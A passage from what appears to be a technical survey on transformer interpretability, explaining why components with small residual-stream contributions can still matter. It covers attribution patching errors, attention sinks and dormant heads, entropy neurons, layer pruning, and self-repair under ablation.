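The same example shows that the first-order estimate can be poor even for a very short contribution. If A is the correct token, removing the contribution of norm 1 raises the loss from 0.20 to 1.31, an increase of 1.11. The estimate $-g \cdot c$ is only 0.46, because the gradient is small when the model already gives the correct token a fairly high probability, and it grows as the contribution is removed.

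Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyze this error. If a replacement changes a component's output by $\delta$, the true effect on the chosen metric differs from the estimate by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric. If $H$ doesn't change too abruptly, the remainder is at most proportional to $\|\delta\|^3$. In the two-token example, including the term with $H$ raises the estimate from 0.46 to 0.92. For a small enough $\delta$ the first-order estimate must become accurate (unless it is zero), but how small is small enough depends on the curvature. A contribution 1% as long as the stream was too large here because it moved the logit difference by 2.5.

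Zhang and Wang compared the estimates with real replacements in 14 combinations of model and task, using models with up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error as a share of the range of true effects went from 7.4% for Gemma-2-2B, on a task that requires continuing with a larger number, to 68.7% for Pythia-410M on factual questions. In GPT-2, a head that detects repeated tokens had the seventh-largest effect on indirect object identification, but its estimated effect was 4.4 times too small and ranked 27th.

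Where the estimate will fail can't be predicted from a component's own activation function, because most of the error comes from non-linear steps later in the network. The curvature of the whole network was between 2 and 66 times the local curvature, and the two had almost no correlation (r = 0.04). Using the local curvature to correct the estimates gave errors above 750%.

Calculating $\delta^{\top} H \delta$ for the whole network works better and takes one more backward pass. It reduced the 7.4% error to 0.6%. But for Pythia-410M on indirect object identification, it raised the error from 22% to 47%, because the changes were too large for even a second-order formula. Splitting each change into five smaller steps brought the error down to 18%.

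The most serious failures for judging importance are false negatives, where an important component gets an estimate near zero. One of the two causes Kramár and colleagues identify is saturated attention. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, with a weight of 0.0025 on one of them. Raising that token's score by 6 raises its weight to about 0.5. But the weight hardly responds to a small change in the score, so the first-order estimate predicts an increase of only 0.015. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the general rule that a small weight $\alpha$ becomes large only when the score changes by about $\log(1/\alpha)$, which is 6 in this case. Kramár and colleagues fix the problem by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for what comes after them.

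The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect and its indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. If the estimate overstates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01, and the component looks a tenth as important as it is. Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk by blocking the gradient through one layer at a time and averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates.

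*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* found that attribution patching was no more accurate in a version of GPT-2 small without normalization. Normalization had been another suspected source of error because it is non-linear and occurs before every sublayer. The comparison covered only the residual stream before each layer, on one task. According to *Whose Effect Is It?*, whether the first-order approximation is adequate remains an open problem. A large estimate is a good reason to test a component, but components with small estimates may still be important.

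### Amplification by later layers

A contribution in an early or middle layer can also matter because later layers enlarge the difference it makes. If each layer multiplied the difference by 1.3, it would be about 190 times as large after 20 layers. A contribution 0.1% as long as the stream would then have grown into a difference 19% as long as the stream, assuming the stream's length stayed the same.

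The gain of 1.3 is only an illustration, but noise experiments by Basu and colleagues give some idea of the gain in a real model. At layer 12 of LLaMA-2-7B, the squared relative error grew by a factor of 1.043, which is a gain of about 1.02 in length. Twenty layers with this gain would amplify a difference by a factor of only 1.5. However, the experiments used noise spread over many directions. A model could amplify a few directions strongly and most others very little, and a trained sublayer may write in one of those few.

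Hinostroza and colleagues use amplification to prove that a layer with a very low cosine score can be essential. They show that for any set of distinct labeled texts and any positive number $\epsilon$, however small, there is a transformer that labels every text correctly and whose lowest-scoring layer has a score of exactly $\epsilon$. Removing that layer makes the transformer get every label wrong.

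The simplest version of the proof uses three layers and a stream with three entries. The model chooses class 0 if the first entry is larger than the second and class 1 if the second is larger. It ignores the third entry. All the texts belong to class 0, and every token starts with the same vector. With the two free constants in the proof set to 1 and 100, the stream develops as follows:

| Point in the model | Stream | Layer's cosine score | Stream if layer 2 is missing |
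|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0, 1, 0) | | (0, 1, 0) |
| After layer 1 | (0, 1, 100) | 0.990 | (0, 1, 100) |
| After layer 2 | (1, 1, 100) | 0.00005 | (0, 1, 100) |
| After layer 3 | (101, 1, 0) | 0.990 | (0, 1, 0) |

Layer 3 adds 100 times the first entry to that entry and subtracts 100 from the third. With layer 2, the first entry ends far above the second, so the model correctly predicts class 0. If layer 2 is removed, layer 3 has nothing to amplify and the model predicts class 1.

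The construction requires a later layer that amplifies the small change and a residual stream with dimensions that don't affect the answer. Other layers can then get high scores by making large changes in those dimensions. Layer 1 does nothing useful here, yet its score is almost 20,000 times that of layer 2.

In this simple version, layer 2 adds the same vector for every text, so mean ablation would do no damage. The general proof handles any set of labels by using more dimensions, and its decisive layer adds a different vector for each class. If the number of classes is odd, the model may still label one class correctly after the removal, but relabeling the classes fixes this. In both versions, Hinostroza and colleagues set the attention output to zero and choose the learned scales and shifts to undo the normalization.

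The theorem shows that no positive threshold on the cosine score makes removing a layer safe in every possible transformer. It doesn't show how often training produces layers whose small contributions decide the output, because the researchers chose the weights by hand, including a hundredfold gain in one layer. They argue that both conditions can arise naturally, since much of what a language model computes is irrelevant to any one task, and they cite layer 16 of OLMo as an example of amplification.

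That interpretation of OLMo is plausible, but Hinostroza and colleagues infer the amplification from the damage rather than measuring it. The layer's contribution could also lie in a direction that directly affects the output, like the short contribution in the two-token example. Running the model with and without the layer and comparing the two streams at every later depth could distinguish these explanations. If amplification is responsible, the relative difference between the streams should start small and grow.

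### Changing the scale without changing the function

A model can also write a signal with a small norm and read it with large weights. Take a direction $u$ that holds little of the stream's total norm. Suppose the embeddings and every sublayer wrote only a tenth as much along $u$, and every matrix that reads the stream weighted the component along $u$ ten times as heavily. Without normalization, the two changes would cancel exactly.

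With normalization, they almost cancel, but one first has to combine the learned scale of each normalization step with the matrices that follow it. Cancedda (2024) does this for the LLaMa2 models in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* and notes that it doesn't change the function the model computes. RMSNorm then only divides the stream by a single number, which depends on the norm of the whole stream.

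Suppose that the stream has a norm of 100 and a component of 5 along $u$. Reducing this component to 0.5 lowers the stream's norm by only 0.12%, so later sublayers receive almost the same inputs as before. But a contribution of length 5 along $u$ shrinks to 0.5, which lowers its relative norm by a factor of about 10 and its cosine score by a factor of about 100. The first-order estimate $-g \cdot c$ stays almost the same because the gradient along $u$ is now ten times as large, which is an advantage over any measure based on size alone.

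A model with small contributions can compute almost the same function as one with larger contributions, but the lengths in trained models aren't necessarily arbitrary. Weight decay discourages extreme scales. If the writing and reading weights for a direction start with equal sums of squares, making the writing weights ten times smaller and the reading weights ten times larger raises their combined sum of squares about 50-fold. In low-precision arithmetic, rounding errors can also obscure a very weak signal. These pressures may partly explain why size and importance are related in practice, even though the function doesn't require them to be.

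### Features with equal roles and unequal sizes

Experimental evidence indicates that signals a network uses in the same way can have very different sizes after training. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network of four fully connected layers on lists of 32 binary digits. The network had to report an easy feature, the value of a single input, and a hard one, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. After training, it reported both with perfect accuracy on new data.

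In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) then examined the layer just before the output. They defined a feature's computational role as its contribution to the output once the network has computed it. By this definition the two features had equal roles, since each determined one answer through the same kind of final classification. To find how strongly the layer represented each feature, they predicted the layer's activations from that feature alone and measured how much of the variance this explained. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one around 5%.

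Without the hard feature, the network could only guess at one of its two answers, yet judging the features by variance would make the hard one seem unimportant. Principal component analysis, a standard method for summarizing activations, can mislead in the same way because it finds the directions with the most variance. In a plot of the first two components, the activations formed two clear clusters according to the easy feature, with no clear sign of the hard one.

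The order of learning explains part of the difference. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, and its variance kept growing long afterward, particularly while the network was learning the hard feature. When the researchers trained the hard feature first, the difference narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. A network can also compute a non-linear feature through several intermediate patterns, which spread the feature's variance over more directions. In a wider set of experiments, the difference disappeared when the researchers both counted all patterns of the relevant inputs and trained the hard feature first.

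A tenfold difference in variance is about a threefold difference in length. That is enough to make the ranking by size misleading, but it is far from the extreme ratios in the theorem by Hinostroza and colleagues. The network was also not a transformer, and the experiment measured features within one layer's activations, not the contributions of separate sublayers. Lampinen and colleagues found related biases in transformers, where features that the model outputs earlier tend to have stronger representations. They caution that the biases can shift or reverse with the architecture, the training method and the task.

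### Directions that the logits barely register

An important contribution can also go unnoticed if it lies in directions of the residual stream that have little direct effect on any logit. To study these directions in LLaMa2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Cancedda decomposed the output matrix and ranked directions by how strongly the matrix responds to them. Cancedda then divided the directions into 20 equal bands and called the band with the weakest response "dark".

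Several sublayers write mainly in the dark band, and the model depends on some of what they write there. Cancedda tested whether these sublayers are instead useless, with their outputs steered by training to where they do no harm, by removing bands from the outputs of individual MLPs and from the stream after each layer. The loss was measured on 405 English prompts. Among the MLPs of the 13-billion model, filtering those of layers 0 and 3 (counting from 0) had by far the largest effects on the loss. For layer 3, the loss stayed high until the filter let through the last, dark 5% of directions.

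Most of this effect comes from attention sinks. A head has to distribute all its attention even when no token has useful information, and it can put the excess on the marker at the start of the text. The MLP in layer 3 writes a long, almost completely dark vector at that marker, which attracts the excess attention. Because the vector is dark, copying parts of it to other tokens interferes little with their predictions. The last few layers erase the vector.

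Cancedda checked this explanation by exchanging the filtered parts of the stream between prompts instead of deleting them. The exchange scrambles information at every token except the start marker, whose vector is identical in all prompts. The dark band no longer had special importance for the loss under this exchange, but it did again when Cancedda deleted information only at the start marker. The model tolerated the removal of other directions fairly well as long as the filter preserved the dark band. Removing a quarter of the directions after layer 12 raised the loss from 2.47 to 2.74.

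These results are evidence against judging a contribution by its direct effect on the logits. They don't support the claim that short contributions can be important, because the vector at the start marker is very long. Measuring its norm there would reveal this, but an average that excludes the first token would not.

### Entropy neurons

A large contribution can also have less effect on the model's choice than its size suggests. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in the last MLP that have unusually large output weights but affect all logits almost equally, so they should barely change the output probabilities. But weight decay penalizes large weights, and Stolfo and colleagues inferred that training would preserve these only if they were useful. They too inferred importance from size, but from the size of weights rather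 than contributions.

The neurons act through the final normalization. In GPT-2 small, the output matrix barely responds to about a dozen of the stream's 768 directions, and these neurons write almost exclusively in those directions. Their contributions lengthen the stream but have almost no direct effect on the logits. The normalization then divides by a larger number, which shrinks all the logits and the differences between them. The contribution of norm 50 in the two-token example worked the same way, leaving B ahead but making the model a little less sure. These neurons are called entropy neurons because the entropy of the output probabilities is higher when the model is less certain.

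To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced individual neurons' activations with their means on 25,600 tokens of web text. They measured the change in loss once with the normalization working as usual and once with its divisor held at the original value. Fixing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For six entropy neurons, it made the change in loss much smaller, in some cases only a small fraction of the full change. Direct logit attribution also holds the divisor fixed, so it would miss most of these neurons' effect.

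Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. In LLaMA2 7B, ablating them changed the entropy of the output but rarely the most likely token. Such neurons therefore look unimportant when measured by accuracy but not by loss. Neurons that lower the model's confidence raise the loss when its prediction is right and reduce it when the prediction is wrong. Lower confidence helps when a text seems to repeat itself, because the model can become very confident in a wrong continuation.

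If entropy neurons work by changing the divisor, they should stop working when the divisor can't change. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* provides this test by replacing each normalization step in GPT-2 with one that divides by a fixed average, while fine-tuning the model. On text similar to its training data, GPT-2 Medium had a loss of 2.76 without normalization, compared with 2.74 for an equally fine-tuned version that kept it.

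The same three neurons met the criteria for entropy neurons in both the original model and the one without normalization, so they still had large output weights. Mean-ablating each neuron changed the loss in the original model but not in the one without normalization. The model without normalization was also overconfident, with an average output entropy of 2.53 instead of 2.86.

Fine-tuning accounts for part of the change, since the neurons' effects were also considerably weaker in the fine-tuned version with normalization. But the effects disappeared completely only in the version without normalization, as the proposed mechanism predicts. The researchers doubt that losing these neurons explains all of the overconfidence. Without normalization, attention and MLP sublayers throughout the model receive inputs that vary more in length, which may also make it harder for them to represent uncertainty.

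## Components that matter only for some inputs or tasks

A contribution is "consistently" small only if it is small on every relevant input. Researchers measure it on only a sample of inputs, and an average can hide rare large contributions even within that sample.

### A head that acts on one token in a hundred

Suppose an attention head has a relative norm of 0.001 on 99% of tokens and 0.2 on the other 1%. Its mean relative norm is about 0.003. If every other head in the layer has a relative norm of 0.01 on every token, this head ranks last by mean, although its contribution is 20 times as long as any other head's on 1% of tokens.

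Suppose also that, on that 1% of tokens, the model gives the right next token a probability of 0.9 with the head and 0.01 without it. Removing the head raises the loss on those tokens from 0.11 to 4.61. Averaged over all tokens, the increase is only 0.045, which raises a perplexity of 12.2 to about 12.7. Many engineers would accept that in exchange for a smaller model. But if a correct answer needs three such tokens, the probability of producing all three falls from 73% to one in a million.

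How easily a sample reveals such a head depends on where the 1% of tokens occur. If they are scattered at random, a sample of 500 tokens has a better than 99% chance of containing at least one, and the maximum relative norm will then reflect the head's large contribution. If they occur only in computer code, a sample of encyclopedia articles will miss them however large it is.

### How a head becomes dormant

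A head's output at token $i$ is

$$o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight on token $j$ and $v_j$ is that token's value vector after the output matrix. Because softmax makes the weights sum to 1, a head with nothing to add can put nearly all its attention on a sink. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head is dormant.

For example, suppose a head gives the sink a weight of 0.98, the sink's value vector has length 0.1, and no other value vector is longer than 5. The head's output then has a length of at most 0.2. If the same head, with the same matrices, instead puts a weight of 0.9 on an ordinary token whose value vector has length 5, its output has a length of about 4.5.

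A head's output could also be near zero because several long value vectors cancel, but *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) points out that little cancellation is possible once attention concentrates on one position. The paper trains a single head to output zero at flagged tokens and to reproduce its input at all others. The trained head used one token as a shared sink for the flagged tokens, and the length of that token's value vector approached zero.

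Kobayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, found early evidence of this mechanism in BERT, whose input format places a separator token after each passage. Earlier researchers had noticed that separators receive very large attention weights, yet changing those weights hardly affects the model's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues measured attention weights and the lengths of the transformed vectors on 992 Wikipedia sequences. For separators, the rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69, so heads that gave a separator more attention tended to give it a shorter vector. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and periods and −0.06 for ordinary words.

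The product of weight and vector was generally small for separators, which explains why their large weights had so little effect. BERT also shortened the vectors of common words. The rank correlation between a word's frequency rank and the length of its vector was 0.75, whereas attention weights were almost unrelated to frequency.

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) recommends identifying a dormant head by a high attention weight on a token whose value vector has a low norm. A high weight on a token with little meaning is not enough because, according to the paper, punctuation tokens can attract a lot of attention while also carrying information gathered from the preceding text.

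Softmax attention can solve some tasks accurately only by forming a sink. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, considers sequences that contain a start marker and one trigger token. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the start marker, and at every other position it must output zero. Ran-Milo proves that as the worst-case error of a one-layer model approaches zero, its attention to the start marker approaches 1 at every position except the trigger, with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

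The proof is by contradiction. If a noticeable share of the attention fell on ordinary tokens at positions where the output must be zero, the value matrix would have to shrink those tokens' vectors to almost nothing, and the head then couldn't output their average at the trigger. The marker's value vector must also be close to zero, because at the first position the head can attend only to the marker and must output zero.

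A perfect solution to this task contributes nothing at 999 of the 1,000 positions in a sequence, so its average contribution is tiny. For models with several layers, Ran-Milo proves only that at least one layer has a sink at one or more positions. ReLU attention, whose weights don't have to sum to 1, can solve the task without a sink. The task is artificial, but Ran-Milo cites a similar head in Gemma 7B that acts at apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start marker.

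### Dormant on prose, active on code

Guo, Pai and colleagues (*Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, 2024) found a head in Llama 2 7B whose activity depends on the type of text. On Wikipedia articles, head 25 in layer 16 (counting both from 0) puts its attention on a sink and is dormant. On code from GitHub, it attends to many different tokens. When Guo and colleagues set the head's value vectors to zero, the loss rose considerably on GitHub text but hardly changed on Wikipedia text.

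Someone who studied this head only on Wikipedia text would find that it writes little and that removing it does almost no harm. Both findings would be correct for Wikipedia, but their agreement wouldn't show that the head is unimportant in general, because both come from the same unrepresentative sample.

Head 28 in the same layer shows the opposite pattern to head 25, as it is more dormant on GitHub and more active on Wikipedia. Head 20 is dormant on some inputs and active on others, but Guo and colleagues saw no difference between the two sources. They chose head 25 as their main example because the condition that activates it is easy to interpret, so it isn't evidence that most heads depend so clearly on the source of the text. It does help explain why other researchers could zero many heads without harm when they chose the heads separately for each input.

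Guo and colleagues also reproduced the behavior in a one-layer transformer trained on artificial text. The next character usually depended only on the current one, but after a trigger character ("t", "e" or a space) it was a copy of the character before the trigger. Zeroing the attention sublayer made predictions after triggers worse than random guessing but did not harm the other predictions, which the MLP made.

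One explanation for the attention sink is that two tendencies reinforce each other during training. Where the head isn't needed, attending to ordinary tokens adds noise to the prediction, so training moves attention to a token with a small value vector. Once many tokens attend to that token, its value vector affects all their predictions, so training shrinks the vector further. In a simplified model of this process, the attention score of the start marker grows in proportion to the logarithm of training time. Checkpoints of OLMo 7B showed a similar pattern of rising attention and shrinking value vectors. A head can therefore learn to be dormant on some inputs, and a small output doesn't necessarily mean that training left the head unused.

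### Layers that only some tasks need

Whole layers can be important for one task and not for another, as the earlier removal tests on OLMo and Mistral showed. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) examined which abilities disappear when a layer is removed. They removed one layer at a time from instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, then tested the models on GSM8K, the programming benchmark HumanEval+ and the summarization benchmark XSUM.

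Some removals had almost no effect, including those of early layers in Qwen and some deeper layers in Llama. Others, at depths that varied by model, sharply reduced performance in mathematics and programming. Summarization stayed fairly stable unless the removal damaged the model's ability to write coherent text, so a test on summaries alone would have missed much of the damage.

Repetition doesn't seem to explain why pruned models fail at mathematics, although their output is often repetitive. Near the sharpest drops in Qwen's and Llama's scores, the text remained largely fluent. With layer 24 removed, Mistral produced rambling text after a valid answer, but its scores didn't drop.

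Shrestha and colleagues tested arithmetic separately from the ability to write a long solution, using 200 problems with single-digit answers, such as (7 + 5) − 6. They checked whether the model gave the right digit the highest probability. Removing layers near the middle of Llama substantially lowered both accuracy and the log-probability of the right digit, and the same removals tended to hurt performance on GSM8K. In one GSM8K solution, a pruned model correctly set up 32 × 6 but gave 364 instead of 192, then multiplied 364 by 7, also incorrectly.

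Removing layer 23 of Qwen had a similarly specific effect on programs, sharply increasing the number with unbalanced parentheses. In one example, a pruned model opened an index with a square bracket and closed it with a round one. An average over tokens can hide this kind of error, because most tokens in the program are still correct, even though one wrong bracket stops it from running.

The single-layer tests show that importance depends on the task, but Shrestha and colleagues didn't compare the damage with the size of each layer's contribution. They came closer to doing so when they removed the eight layers of Llama whose outputs had the highest cosine similarity with their inputs. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 79.3% to 0.9%. As a group, these layers were essential to the task even though they barely changed the direction of the residual stream, but the result doesn't show that any one of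 them was essential.

### What fine-tuning restores

Shrestha and colleagues removed about a quarter of the models' layers, then fine-tuned the models on the unpruned versions' answers to general instructions. In the setting that worked best for generation, the Llama model kept 90% of its original score on seven classification benchmarks but only 63% on four generation benchmarks. At best, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral kept 81% to 86% on classification and 46% to 53% on generation.

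These percentages exaggerate the difference, because random guessing earns points on a multiple-choice test. Going by the reported scores, the unpruned Llama model averaged about 64% on the classification benchmarks and the repaired model 59%, while guessing would give 32%. The repaired model therefore kept about 84% of the unpruned model's advantage over guessing, which is below 90% but still well above 63%.

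Pruning also hurt summarization more than the single-layer tests suggested. Gemma kept 76% to 88% of its XSUM score after pruning and fine-tuning, but Mistral kept no more than 11% in any setting.

Training pruned models on the same kind of problem as the test restored only part of their accuracy. Shrestha and colleagues had each unpruned model write eight solutions to every GSM8K training problem, then trained all the weights of the pruned models on these solutions. Llama recovered from 0.9% to 51.5%, and Qwen from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4% before pruning. Mistral reached only 11.3%, compared with 46.1% before pruning.

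The pruned models scored higher with other kinds of training. Llama reached 60.1% when the researchers trained a small set of added weights on answers to general instructions instead of GSM8K solutions. Mistral reached 28.5% after reinforcement learning on GSM8K, though with seven layers removed instead of eight. Shrestha and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't rule out recovery, but the results do show that the lost ability was hard to rebuild with moderate amounts of data and computation.

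### Choosing an answer and writing one

The scoring method can change which layers appear to matter, even when the questions stay the same. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and scored the models on MMLU in three ways. Two methods compared the probabilities the model gave to possible answers, and the third let the model write until it reached a final answer. With the probability-based methods, scores fell mainly when the earliest layers were removed. When the models had to write, removing middle and deep layers also lowered scores substantially.

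Other benchmarks showed a similar contrast. On HellaSwag, which Song and colleagues scored by probabilities, removing an early layer of Llama lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, but removing middle or late layers made almost no difference. On GSM8K, where the model has to write a solution, removing certain layers of Qwen3 8B, such as 6, 23 and 35, lowered accuracy sharply, in the worst cases by more than 50 points. In layer 35, the last layer, removing one of the most important heads lowered accuracy by about 60 points, while removing most of the other heads had little or no effect.

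Song and colleagues conclude that reasoning depends on the middle and deep layers. Comparing HellaSwag with GSM8K can't establish this on its own, because the two benchmarks differ in both subject and scoring. The MMLU comparison is cleaner, but writing an answer requires the model to reason, put the answer in a form the scoring program recognizes, and stop. The results show that deep layers matter for written answers, but not which of these abilities they support.

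Failure to stop is a serious problem in pruned reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) pruned individual weights rather than layers. They tested pruned versions of the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen model on mathematics problems that the original had solved. With half the weights set to zero, the model failed to finish within 16,384 tokens in 3.8% of cases, and with 60% set to zero it failed in 16.8%. The share of finished but wrong answers rose only from 4.5% to 5.4%.

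At 60%, about 41% of the unfinished attempts already contained the right answer, typically 13% of the way through. The models often kept generating repetitive text after that. Allowing four times as many tokens produced at most three more correct solutions in any setting, so the token limit doesn't fully explain the failures.

Nguyen and colleagues also gave the pruned models the original model's reasoning instead of having them generate their own. At the point where the original had stopped, the 7-billion-parameter model with 60% of its weights removed still gave the end-of-reasoning marker a probability of 0.92. It could therefore detect where to stop in the original's reasoning, though its own reasoning often didn't reach such a point. With 70% removed, the probability fell to 0.04, so heavier pruning damages the stopping signal itself.

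A test on fixed text can therefore miss the damage, because it shows up when the pruned model continues text it has generated itself. This doesn't explain every failure after layer removal, since the single-digit arithmetic test requires no decision about when to stop. But it does mean that a low score on written answers is not by itself evidence of lost reasoning.

### What would justify "consistently small"

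A random sample of documents can put an upper bound on how often a contribution is large, though it can't prove that the contribution is small on every input. If the contribution is large somewhere in a share $p$ of documents, the chance that none of $n$ random documents contains a large contribution is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives $p \approx 3/n$. Finding no large contribution in 300 random documents is good evidence, at the 95% level, that fewer than about 1% of documents from the same source contain one.

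The formula should use the number of documents, not tokens. If each of the 300 documents has 1,000 tokens, applying the formula to tokens would give a limit of one in 100,000. That limit would be valid only if large contributions occurred independently from token to token, but a head that responds to code may be active throughout one document and inactive in the next hundred.

The limit also holds only for texts from the same source as the sample. A claim about a general assistant requires separate samples of prose, code, mathematics, other languages, conversations and the model's own answers, including some long texts. On the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", Guo and colleagues found that the heads in layer 24 of OLMo 7B put on average more than 90% of their attention on sinks. A sample of short, simple texts would make many heads look useless in almost any model, because such texts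 don't require what those heads do.

One should record the largest relative norm at any token in each document, report the first token separately, and set the threshold for "large" before looking at the results. Even a good result only limits how common large contributions could be. If 1% of documents could contain one, a service that processes a million documents a day might handle 10,000 such documents every day.

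For a single attention head, the weights can provide an upper limit on the length of the output that doesn't depend on a sample. In a model with RMSNorm and no bias terms, the normalized stream vector has length $\sqrt{d}$ before the learned scale, where $d$ is the number of entries. Let $M$ be the product of that scale, the head's value matrix and its output matrix. The head's output is a weighted average of normalized stream vectors multiplied by $M$, so it can't be longer than $\sqrt{d}$ times the largest factor by which $M$ stretches any vector. If this limit is small compared with the shortest stream the head writes to, the head's contribution is small on every possible input. A head that is only dormant on the sample will usually have a larger limit, because its value vectors for ordinary tokens can still be long.

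## Why removal effects do not add up

Ablating one component only shows how the model performs with all the others in place. So a component may still be important even if its contribution is small on every relevant input and removing it does no measurable harm.

Consider a model that has to choose between a right and a wrong answer, and is right if the difference between their logits is positive. Components A and B supply part of this difference, and the rest of the model supplies a fixed amount:

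| What A and B do | Rest of model | Intact | Without A | Without B | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds 3 | −1 | 5 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| A adds 3; B adds 3 only if A is missing | −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| A adds 4; B subtracts 4 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 6 | 2 |

In the top row, A and B are redundant. Removing either one leaves the answer right, but removing both makes it wrong. The effects on the logit difference add up exactly, but the effects on accuracy and loss don't. If there are only two possible tokens, removing either component raises the loss by 0.12, and removing both raises it by 1.31. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, constructs similar cases, where removing any one component leaves the decision unchanged although nothing in the model compensates for its removal.

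In the middle row, B is a backup. It contributes zero to the intact model and removing it changes nothing, so it looks unimportant by both size and ablation. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that a dormant backup and a component that does nothing can have identical activations, gradients and ablation effects in the intact model. If B's contribution is exactly zero on every input, removing B alone is safe, but removing it after A is not, because B's contribution is no longer zero once A is gone.

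In the bottom row, A and B cancel, so removing both changes nothing. Removing only A makes the answer wrong, which would make A look essential.

### The Hydra effect

Researchers first found backup heads in GPT-2 small while studying how it completes a sentence with the correct one of two names. They suspected the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behavior in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause.

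In one study, researchers used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention or MLP sublayer with its output on other prompts, and measured the change in the logit of the model's top token. They compared this total effect with the sublayer's direct effect. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller, although one would expect it to be at least as large because removing a sublayer also deprives later layers of its output.

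To find out why, McGrath and colleagues measured the direct effect of every later sublayer before and after the ablation. When they ablated the attention sublayer in layer 18, the one in layer 20 raised the top token's logit considerably more than before, while other attention sublayers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Late MLPs, which tended to lower the top token's logit in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation.

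The responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit. An attention sublayer with a direct effect of 2 would then have a total effect of about 0.6. At layer 23 of 32, the direct effect of the ablated sublayer accounted for 92% of the variance in the compensation, and almost all of that compensation came from the MLPs.

These results cover whole attention sublayers on one kind of prompt, but McGrath and colleagues take them as a general warning that more important components may be more likely to withstand ablation.

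### Self-repair in single heads

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) tested individual heads on ordinary text in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. The paper defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3.

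Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on the 2% of tokens where their direct effect was largest. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the original effect, so removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit.

Part of the repair requires no response from any later head or MLP. Let $S$ and $S'$ be the numbers by which the final normalization divides the stream before and after the ablation. If nothing else changes, the logit changes by

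$$\Delta\mathrm{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\mathrm{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

where $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose that the correct token has a logit of 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and removing the head shortens the stream so that $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$, and rescaling has made up for more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling restores about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They treat this figure as a rough indication, partly because they had to cap each token's share between 0 and 100% to avoid extreme values.

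Looking only at the single logit may also overstate how much rescaling repairs. If a competing token has a logit of 14, the same rescaling raises it to 14.28. The correct token's lead then falls from 1 to 0.51. Without rescaling it would have fallen to 0.50, so rescaling repairs almost none of the loss in logit difference.

Another mechanism is a change in how much later components erase. Suppose a component P adds $x$ to a logit and a later component N responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Without P, N has nothing to subtract, so removing P lowers the logit by only $0.3x$. Rushing and Nanda traced much of this behavior to small numbers of neurons. For one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron compensated for at least 10% of the direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. But the neurons involved vary. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for compensation on more than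 16% of the tokens.

In this example, N opposes P in the intact model and stops when P is removed because there is nothing left to oppose, not because it detects that P is missing. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that this explains self-repair in general. They gave pairs of true and false statements to four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and found one or two neurons in each model that carried more than half of the total effect on its verdict. They then moved these neurons' activations in steps from their normal values toward their values on the opposite statement.

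If the loss of the signal switched a backup on, its contribution should stay level at first and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues instead found approximately straight lines:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

Here $E_r$ is the contribution of a later component $r$ to the verdict. The dose $\lambda$ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 for a signal with no information about the answer, and −1 for the opposite signal. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those 68 had a negative slope, meaning they opposed the signal. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the results at other doses fairly well.

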